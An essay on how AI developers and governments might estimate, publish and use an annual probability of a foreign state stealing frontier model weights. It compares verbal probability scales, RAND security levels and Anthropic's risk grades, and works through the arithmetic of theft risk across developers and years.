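> We estimate a 10 percent chance that a foreign state steals the weights of at least one model on our published list between 1 January and 31 December 2027. This includes thefts that nobody discovers and excludes distillation. It covers standard and top-priority operations, by any route, by foreign intelligence and military services and groups acting for them. We assume our new limit on outgoing data will work at every site throughout the year. When we vary our inputs across the values our experts find plausible, the middle 80 percent of results run from 3 to 25 percent. Most of the risk comes from standard operations. We expect two a year and give each a 4 percent chance of success. We expect a top-priority operation once in ten years and give it a 30 percent chance. Our confidence in the evidence is low, because we have staged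 only three simulated attacks and our experts disagreed about suppliers. We will review the estimate by 30 June 2027, or sooner if testers reach the weights.

The inputs give 2 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.11 expected thefts, which converts to a probability of 10.4 percent. The developer rounds this to 10 percent. The central figure should be the average of the results across all plausible inputs. Someone who needs a single number can then use 10 percent without adding a margin for uncertainty, because the average already includes the chance that the risk is much higher or lower. The range shows how far better information might move the figure.

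The assumption about defences matters as much as the range. If the data limit came a year late and each standard operation had an 8 percent chance of success instead of 4, the annual probability would be 17 percent. A reader who knows the assumption can ask in March whether the limit is working.

People who pass the estimate on will shorten it, and each cut removes something a reader needs:

| Shortened version | What the reader can no longer tell |
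|---|---|
| "We estimate a 10 percent chance that a foreign state steals our weights in 2027." | Which defences the figure assumes, how uncertain it is, and whether undiscovered thefts count |
| "There is a 10 percent chance of theft." | Whether the figure covers one year or several, and whether it includes criminals |
| "Theft is very unlikely." | Whether the chance is nearer 1 percent or 20 percent |
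| "The risk is low." | Whether "low" describes the chance of theft, the harm it would do, or some mixture of the two |

A reader who took the second version to cover five years would convert it to 2.1 percent a year, about a fifth of what the developer meant. A developer facing a 1 percent chance and one facing a 20 percent chance could both truthfully use the last version.

### How people read words for probability

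In 1951, the CIA's office for national intelligence estimates wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the office, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official later asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said he would put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds.

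Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they'd had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. He proposed giving each phrase a fixed range, so that "probable" would mean 75 percent, give or take about 12 points, but some colleagues disliked putting numbers on judgement at all.

Fixed ranges don't help much if readers ignore them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as above 90 percent and "very unlikely" as below 10 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each phrase was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also consult the official definitions. A third saw the official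 numerical range printed beside each phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

The groups without printed numbers gave answers too close to 50 percent, reading "very likely" as less likely than the panel meant and "very unlikely" as more likely. Access to the definitions did little to correct this, but putting numbers inside the sentences brought the answers closer to the official meanings. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages.

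In *Verbal Probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested how 924 people interpreted the probability phrases used by American intelligence analysts. An average of 32 percent of interpretations matched the official ranges when people saw only the words, and 66 percent did when the range appeared in brackets after each phrase. Showing the ranges in a separate window, or in a note under the mouse pointer, made no substantial difference. A developer should therefore print the number beside the word every time rather than rely on a glossary. Even then, about a third of interpretations may be wrong.

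### The American and British scales

Intelligence agencies now publish ranges much like those Kent wanted. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the American ranges, and the British government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment issues a "probability yardstick".

| US directive | Range | UK yardstick | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
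| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

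An American intelligence analyst would call a 42 percent chance of theft "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility". The two phrases would probably lead to different decisions, even though the estimate is the same. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, so it has no phrase for an estimate of 7 percent. The IPCC uses "unlikely" for anything up to 33 percent, so a 3 percent chance is "unlikely" in a climate report and "remote" in an intelligence report. "Likely" starts at 66 percent on the IPCC's scale and at 55 percent on the intelligence scales.

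Both intelligence scales are coarse at the low end, where a well-defended developer would hope to fall. If five developers each face a 1 percent chance of theft, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses its weights that year is 4.9 percent. If each faces a 5 percent chance, it is 22.6 percent. All five could describe their own risk as "remote" in both cases, so the number is more informative than the phrase at this end of the scale.

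### Probability and confidence

Probability is how likely the event is, and confidence is how good the evidence for that judgement is. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and anyone who has tested the coin can state this with high confidence. The American directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because a phrase like "we have low confidence that theft is likely" leaves readers unsure whether the evidence is weak or theft is unlikely.

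Confidence matters because it determines how far an estimate should move when new evidence arrives. Suppose two developers both give a standard state operation a 4 percent chance of success. The first has evidence equivalent to 100 realistic trials with four successes. The second has little more than a guess, equivalent to five trials with 0.2 successes. Each then stages one more realistic attack, and the attackers reach the weights. The first developer's estimate rises to 5 in 101, or about 5 percent. The second's rises to 1.2 in 6, or 20 percent. An official who had seen only "4 percent" from both could not have known that the second estimate was much less certain.

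Low confidence can also justify a higher probability, as doubt about whether a network is isolated does. If an argument implies that the chance of some disaster is 0.1 percent a year, but there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is 5 percent, the average is 0.59 percent. The developer should state that average and explain separately that most of it comes from doubt about the argument.

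### Anthropic's "low" and "very low"

The grades in Anthropic's risk reports cover catastrophic harms, not weight theft, but a developer that published a grade for theft might well use the same words.

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", from sabotage and known weapons "very low but not negligible", and from novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Its summary gives no percentages and no time period. Writing about the August report, thezvi said there didn't seem to be a strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", which made the conclusion "kind of vibey". He would have been inclined to call the risk from misaligned models "medium", while Anthropic called it "low". Without definitions, it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the danger or only about the word.

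"Risk" is ambiguous too. In its August argument about misalignment, Anthropic treats risk as expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by the damage it would do. In February the company wrote that it sometimes estimates expected damage roughly and sometimes reasons informally about likelihood and severity. If risk means expected harm, "low" isn't a probability. The difference is large for catastrophes. American analysts could call a 1 percent yearly chance "remote", but Anthropic points out that this chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage.

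The February grade for novel weapons helpfully separates the level of risk from the uncertainty. In August, Anthropic combined the two when it raised its misalignment grade from "very low" to "low". Recent incidents had made it less certain, though it said its arguments probably still supported "very low". As the example of the doubtful argument shows, raising the grade may be the right response to uncertainty. But a reader who sees only the new grade can't tell whether Anthropic found more danger or became less sure of its reasoning.

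Undefined grades also make corrections hard to interpret. Rud.is reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. When the company discovered this, it retroactively changed its February grade for known weapons to "low". A correction from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would call for a very different response than one from 0.1 to 5 percent, but the change to "low" could describe either.

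METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, said in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the evidence behind one "very low" grade was much coarser than the grade itself. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey asking 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could, with modest improvements to the tools around it, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey could not distinguish staff who thought the chance was 40 percent from those who thought it was zero.

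METR recommended adding an option below 1 percent or letting people write any percentage. It agreed that the risk was very low, but it needed other evidence to conclude this, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A developer that asks its security staff about weight theft could easily make the same mistake, because "unlikely" would cover nearly every estimate worth distinguishing.

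### Whether to publish the number

Publishing the probability of theft as a range without decimals avoids making it look far more exact than the evidence allows. Replacing the numbers with an adjective would hide the uncertainty without reducing it. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics to the categories that common phrases imply, which consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Those forecasters could learn from their scores on questions that had resolved, but an estimator of weight theft has no such feedback. The difference between 10 and 11 percent therefore probably means nothing here, though the difference between 3 and 10 percent may mean a lot.

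A report can give a yearly probability for a very uncertain danger and state its conditions plainly. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. This assumes that AI enables another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates both to make a virus as complex as influenza and to plan an attack. The increase equals 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A reader can dispute the condition or the death toll, as thezvi disputed Anthropic's inputs for novel weapons.

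The risk of helping attackers is more serious for theft than for most dangers, because the attacker may read the estimate. An intelligence service deciding whether to mount an operation wants to know its chance of success. It would learn little about that from the annual probability, since two operations a year with a 5 percent chance each give almost the same figure as one operation every five years with a 50 percent chance. It would learn much more from the reasons behind the estimate. In the invented statement, the developer could publish the 10 percent and the range, and keep the 4 percent and the disagreement about suppliers for a confidential version.

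Changes between reports could still help an attacker. If a developer's figure jumped from 10 to 25 percent in six months, a foreign intelligence service might guess that the developer had found a weakness it couldn't fix quickly. The developer could delay publication until it had fixed the weakness, but the public would then have the least information when the risk was highest. A government agency with the right clearances would need the new figure immediately.

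Lawyers might worry that, after a theft, customers or investors could accuse a company that published 15 percent of knowingly accepting the danger, or one that published 1 percent of misleading them. But a word like "low" can mislead people too. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A range with its assumptions and reasons seems easier to defend as reasonable than an unexplained "low", though courts have not settled this.

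The most troubling objection is that publication would add to the pressure insiders already face to estimate low. Once investors compare developers' figures, a security chief who thinks the answer is 20 percent will have to explain why a rival published 5 percent. Anthropic's staff survey shows how bias might enter without anyone intending it. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave the model a better chance than the lowest option. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant. Four then moved to the lowest option, and the fifth never directly answered the question. METR saw no reason to think there had been strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations. It noted that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could lower the result.

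The same pressure applies to adjectives, where it is harder to detect because nobody can score them. A developer could reduce this pressure by recording each expert's private estimate before managers see the results, and by giving an auditor both those estimates and the final figure.

Anthropic has tried something similar with other risks. It showed METR and an internal review team the passages it had removed from the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), and asked both whether the removals were appropriate. METR also saw unpublished evidence, under a nondisclosure agreement, when it reviewed the February 2026 report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review. The review was published without redactions, but METR wants to limit the company's control to removing sensitive details. If a developer can block an auditor's review, the audit offers weak protection against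 an estimate that is too low.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it hadn't done so by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An audit of a weight-theft estimate could be useful even if the figure stayed secret. The auditor could announce whether the estimate was above or below a threshold such as 5 percent, whether the evidence supported it, and whether managers had changed it. The developer could publish the full estimate two or three years later, after replacing the defences described in it. Outsiders could then compare its reasoning with what had become known about attacks in the year it covered.

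## Use the estimate in government without reading a level as zero risk

No developer publishes an annual probability of weight theft, so ministers and their staff are more likely to hear a security level, or a phrase such as "secure against state actors". They have to make plans that depend on whether a state gets the model. If they take the level to mean that theft can't happen, those plans won't allow for it.

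### How a level turns into a guarantee

Suppose an auditor finds that a company has every measure on RAND's SL4 list. The auditor writes that the company has taken the steps experts considered the minimum for stopping most standard state operations. The company shortens this to "meets SL4" in its press release. A civil servant with one line to explain SL4 writes "secure against state actors". Without anyone having lied, the minister concludes that no state can steal the model.

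The mistake was easy to make because the level names an attacker but gives no probability, so there was no number to pass on. An audit result is also only a pass or a fail, so a company that barely passed looks the same as one that passed comfortably. When someone shortens a text, they cut "likely" and "most" first. The minister wanted to know what would happen if a state attacked the company's defences, but the auditor had checked how they were designed.

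Some public accounts already call the levels a standard, which RAND did not intend. Daily Sabah, reporting the Financial Times rating of OpenAI and Anthropic, called the levels "a widely accepted set of standards". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting companies' internal models, calls SL3 "a standard". Nevo and colleagues had written that the levels "are not meant to be used as a standard", and RAND describes its later scale for algorithmic insights as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". An official who hears that a company complies with a standard may ask no further questions.

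But the essay adds that SL3 isn't designed to stop states, and Daily Sabah's article is about the risk from state hackers, so neither misled readers on the main point. The worry that officials will read a level as a promise is inferred from how the levels work, not from decisions officials have made. Rosen and Neuberger, the former officials Gupta quotes, thought the companies needed much more security. A poor rating is hard to mistake for a guarantee, but the misreading becomes more likely once a company announces that it has reached SL4 or SL5. SL5 will sound the most secure, although its definition is the most cautious of the five.

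### What RAND's rule leaves uncovered

The way RAND built the levels also leaves some risk. When Nevo and colleagues assigned protective measures to levels, they counted an attack method as feasible for a class of attacker only if its feasibility score was above 1, and a score of 1 meant up to a 20 percent chance of success. A method with a 15 percent chance would therefore count as infeasible, and the level wouldn't need a measure against it.

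Counting the scores of 1 in RAND's table shows where this matters:

| Level | Methods scored 1 for the attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 23 of 38 | Bribery, extortion, wiretaps |
| SL3 | 9 of 38 | Getting the attacker's own candidate hired, armed break-in |
| SL4 | 1 of 38 | Military takeover |
| SL5 | None | |

The gap is large at SL3, roughly where the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic. RAND's text gives eight such methods at that level, but its table lists nine. States are better than criminals at nearly all of them, including getting a candidate hired, so a company at SL3 may have no specific defence against some methods that suit an intelligence service well.

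At SL4 the rule excludes only military takeover, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from measures that are in place but fail. It would therefore also be false to tell an official that every SL4 system has a 20 percent chance of theft. The scores don't measure the chance of a completed theft, since partial progress counts as success. Some measures also help against methods they weren't meant for, as when SL3's programme to detect disloyal staff might catch a planted employee. Nevo and colleagues used the rule as a guide and adjusted the lists with their experts, so the rule doesn't determine exactly what each level contains.

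Small risks can still add up. If each of the nine methods had a 2 percent chance of ending in theft (an invented figure), an attacker who tried all nine would have a 16.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts were independent (1 − 0.98^9).

### Three comparable cases

Other fields offer some evidence on whether officials lose track of the remaining risk. In early 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance" of ultimate success. The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, failed within three days. According to Peter Wyden's 1979 history of the invasion, David Gray, the general who led the assessment, had put the chance of success at about 30 percent, but the paper that went to the president didn't include that number.

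This example shows that a probability can be lost before it reaches a decision-maker, but not that the omission caused Kennedy's decision. The planners moved the landing site after the assessment, and Kennedy had other reasons to go ahead. Nobody can know whether seeing "30 percent" would have stopped him.

Flood protection is a closer match. A "100-year flood" has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, so a house on the edge of that flood zone has a 26 percent chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99^30). American rules generally require flood insurance for a federally backed mortgage inside the zone, but not behind a levee that the government has accredited against the 100-year flood. A larger flood can still flow over that levee, and a smaller one can break it. Because the insurance rule treats a level of protection as a yes or a no, owners behind the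 levee may reasonably conclude that they have nothing to insure against. Unlike a flood, a state trying to steal model weights can also look for the weakest point in the defenses.

A security certificate may be a poor guide to the following months, as the payment-card industry shows. Auditors certified the American retailer Target as meeting the industry's security standard in September 2013. By mid-December, criminals using a refrigeration contractor's credentials had stolen about 40 million card numbers. After an earlier breach at another certified company, Heartland Payment Systems, a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. If a breach is always treated as evidence that the company had stopped complying, no breach can count against the standard, and officials learn very little in advance from knowing that a company is compliant.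 If a developer at SL4 lost its weights, people might similarly argue that it had stopped meeting SL4 before the theft.

US intelligence agencies judged in 2023 that several foreign services could penetrate and disrupt various kinds of American critical infrastructure. Nevo and colleagues inferred that those industries' requirements and resources were not enough to keep foreign states out consistently.

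### The sum over developers and years

A government has to consider the risk to every developer for as long as its policy lasts. If four developers each face a 3 percent chance of theft a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft over five years (20 developer-years) is 1 − 0.97^20, or 45.6 percent.

| Annual chance for each developer | Four developers, one year | Four developers, five years |
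|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 18.2% |
| 3% | 11.5% | 45.6% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 87.8% |

All four companies could truthfully tell the government that theft was very unlikely in the coming year, and the government would still face a nearly even chance of at least one theft over five years. No company has much reason to calculate this combined risk, since none is responsible for the others.

The true figure is probably lower than 45.6 percent because the developers share suppliers and attackers. In the extreme case where a state steals from all four or from none, the four count as one developer and the five-year chance is 14.1 percent. Uncertainty about the 3 percent annual chance also lowers the figure slightly. If the annual chance is equally likely to be 1 percent for every developer or 5 percent for every developer, the five-year figure averages 41.2 percent.

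A government can also work backwards from a risk target. To keep the chance of any theft over five years to at most 5 percent, it would need each of four independent developers to reduce its yearly probability of theft to about 0.26 percent, or one in 390.

### Plans that fail if a theft happens

American plans often rely on staying ahead of China. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the lead at only six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, cites estimates of seven to ten months and suggests that investment and controls on chip exports could preserve or widen the lead.

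The risk that theft poses to a plan depends on how long the plan needs a lead to last. Suppose a government wants to use a nine-month lead to test a dangerous model before anyone else has one. If four developers each have a 3 percent chance of a theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in those nine months is 8.7 percent, which the government might accept. On the same assumptions, a plan that needs five years without a theft would fail almost half the time.

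A theft needn't destroy the whole lead, because the thief doesn't get the chips. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* argues that a temporary advantage in computing power could become permanent if AI systems start improving themselves. OpenAI planned to give its automated research "intern" about eight times as much effective computing power as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had in total. Export controls would therefore keep some of their value after a theft. But the thief could use all its chips to run or improve the stolen model, so a plan should treat the lead in chips and the lead in models separately, because one can be lost without the other.

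The US lead over China in AI may be smaller than officials think. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might have very good models it hasn't released. If so, China would gain less from a theft, and a plan that relied on the US lead would be weak even with perfect security.

A government that assumes zero risk will also have no response ready. Nevo and colleagues consider it important to plan how to limit the harm after a theft but left this out of their study, so a government that adopted only their security levels would have no such plan. A response plan could set out who warns banks and power companies, and whether the developer uses its own copy of the model to find software flaws before the thief does. It could also cover suspected thefts, since proof may take years.

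Expected damage gives a rough idea of what such a plan is worth. If a theft would cause $100 billion of damage, the chance of one is 11.5 percent a year, and the plan would prevent a tenth of the damage, the plan saves an average of $1.15 billion a year. An official who treats the chance as zero would value the plan at nothing. The $100 billion and the tenth are invented, and the 11.5 percent depends on the assumed 3 percent.

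Much of the response also has to be in place beforehand. Anthropic (2026) argues in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments, that society's most important defences, such as hardened infrastructure and stockpiles, take years to build and can't be set up during a crisis.

### What the law asks for

The European Union comes closest to asking for probabilities. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance by other means, and enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026. Companies that sign the code commit to a framework meant to keep systemic risks "acceptable". Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), they will often need at least state-of-the-art measures, unless less advanced measures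 can conclusively rule the risk out.

The code requires signatories to name the attackers their security defences should stop, which is similar to how RAND defines its levels. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may do so in words such as "unlikely". Those risks include AI-assisted weapons and cyber attacks, and the code treats weight theft mainly as something that could lead to them. A company can therefore follow the code without estimating the yearly chance of a theft. However, the Commission can request information under its enforcement powers, so it might be able to ask for that estimate.

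California's SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders, and update it at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The framework must also cover, among other topics, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but the company chooses what to promise in it.

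California's reporting rule treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign service that copied a model and quietly used it for research might never trigger a report. Anthropic's June proposals would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as an incident, and give the developer 15 days to report it after discovering it or having good reason to believe it had happened.

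The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, required "reasonable" safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The state has since amended the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that an Illinois law taking effect the same day requires large developers to adopt safeguards for their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. That goes further than requiring developers to describe their safeguards, but safeguards can still fail against a state.

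At the federal level, President Trump rejected calls for AI regulation in a speech to the United Nations in September 2026, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. None of the state laws appears to require a probability of theft, and neither would Anthropic's proposals. Anthropic would have developers test their defences and tell an agency what categories of weakness the testers found and whether they had been fixed. An estimator would also want to know in how many tests the testers obtained the weights, and a government could easily require developers to report that too.

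### How much risk is acceptable

A government that receives an estimate still has to decide whether the probability is low enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, and all scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The frameworks relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

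Stelling and colleagues want companies to state a maximum risk as a probability and a severity, a practice they consider normal in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Otherwise a company sets its tolerance implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders can't easily examine that choice. It would also be obvious if a company relaxed a written limit. They would then use the limit to set in advance how strong the protection must be at each level of model capability. A company that couldn't provide that protection would pause.

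Nuclear and aviation regulators aim for probabilities much lower than 3 percent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. A 3 percent yearly chance of weight theft is 300 times that rate. Aviation regulators expect failures that would destroy a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

Core damage is a fairly good comparison because, like theft, it needn't lead to mass harm. A reactor's containment building may hold the radiation in, as it mostly did at Three Mile Island in 1979. Nothing contains stolen weights, but the thief may use them only for research. If one theft in 100 led to a catastrophe (an invented figure), a 3 percent yearly chance of theft from one developer would mean a 0.03 percent yearly chance of catastrophe. The acceptable chance of theft therefore depends on what the model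 can do. A government could reasonably tolerate 5 percent for a model that writes good software, but less than 0.5 percent for one that can design weapons.

The cost of security also matters, and especially how much it slows research. Suppose strict controls slow a country's AI research by 10 percent, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and a theft would wipe out a nine-month lead. Cutting the national chance of theft from 40 to 10 percent a year saves an average of 2.7 months of lead (0.3 × 9), so the controls are worth it. If another 10 percent slowdown would cut the chance from 10 to 3 percent, it would save only 0.63 months (0.07 × 9) and lose 1.2. A government that cared only about the lead would stop at a 10 percent chance of theft. One that also feared misuse of the stolen model might accept the second slowdown, because harm from misuse doesn't shrink when the country's own research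 speeds up.

### Mandates, state help and the cost to one company

Neuberger wants the government to require more of the companies. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues mainly that disclosure rules can't keep out spies, and describes what stronger requirements might be. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to be open about their safety tests and keep the weights secret, with the state enforcing that secrecy. The most dangerous models would need government-audited data centres and staff with security clearances, and the models and methods would be classified as state secrets.

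He also relays Gladstone AI's judgement that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important intellectual property, including weights. No public evidence confirms this. An official who believed it would think 3 percent a year far too low and would probably want a response plan first.

Others put more weight on the state's duty to help. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that the government work with industry to raise security requirements for AI companies and data centres, as part of a wider plan to protect the American lead (CNAS, 2025). Rosen also calls for classified threat assessments, which only a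 government can supply.

The case for public money is that a theft would harm the rest of society more than it would harm the company. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies have too little incentive to make the massive investment SL5 would require. It favours a public-private partnership but warns that government involvement has its own risks.

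Suppose a security programme costs $400 million a year and lowers the annual chance of theft from 8 to 3 percent. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion, the programme saves it an average of $250 million a year, so a board that looked only at profit would reject it. If the theft would cost the country $50 billion, the same programme saves the country an average of $2.5 billion a year. The government could require the company to run the programme, or could make it worthwhile for the company with a subsidy of a little over $150 million a year.

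Arnold combines the two by describing security spending as a joint investment by the state. That seems most sensible for SL4 and SL5, where developers need things they can't buy, such as intelligence about their attackers. But a ministry that has paid for SL4 will want to announce that it works, so the people who estimate the remaining risk shouldn't report to the people who run the programme.

According to Arnold, supporters of lighter regulation answer that companies already have strong reasons to act responsibly and that rules would slow American innovation. Companies do have an incentive to prevent theft, since a developer loses a valuable asset in one, but the example shows why that incentive may be too small. Slower innovation is a real drawback, and a government can weigh it only if it has some idea of how much each measure lowers the risk.

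### What levels do better than a number

Levels are still worth using because an auditor can check whether a data cap exists, how many people can reach the weights and whether two of them have to approve a request. Inspection can't show whether the yearly probability of theft is 3 percent, and a few years without a known theft would fit 3 percent and 6 percent almost equally well.

A company can also use levels to decide what to do next. Nevo and colleagues note that general security frameworks increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements, so organisations can reach very different ideas of what is enough. They accept that this may be fine when a company risks only its own money, but not when a breach would affect everyone. They also acknowledge that a fixed list of requirements can draw attention away from what a particular organisation needs.

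Nuclear regulation shows that a government can use both approaches. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses probabilities for accidents. For sabotage, it defines the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat and stages mock assaults to test the guards. It can estimate how often pumps fail from the records of thousands of pumps, but it has no comparable record for saboteurs. Weight theft also lacks such a record, which is a good argument for making a level the legal requirement and using the probability for planning.

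A minister's briefing could then include an invented passage like this one:

> In March 2027, auditors found every SL4 measure in place at the company. We still estimate a 3 percent chance that a foreign state steals the company's weights this year. If the other three developers face the same risk, the chance of at least one theft among the four in five years is between about 15 and 45 percent, depending on how many weaknesses they share. If we learn of a theft or have good reason to suspect one, the cyber agency will warn infrastructure operators the same day.
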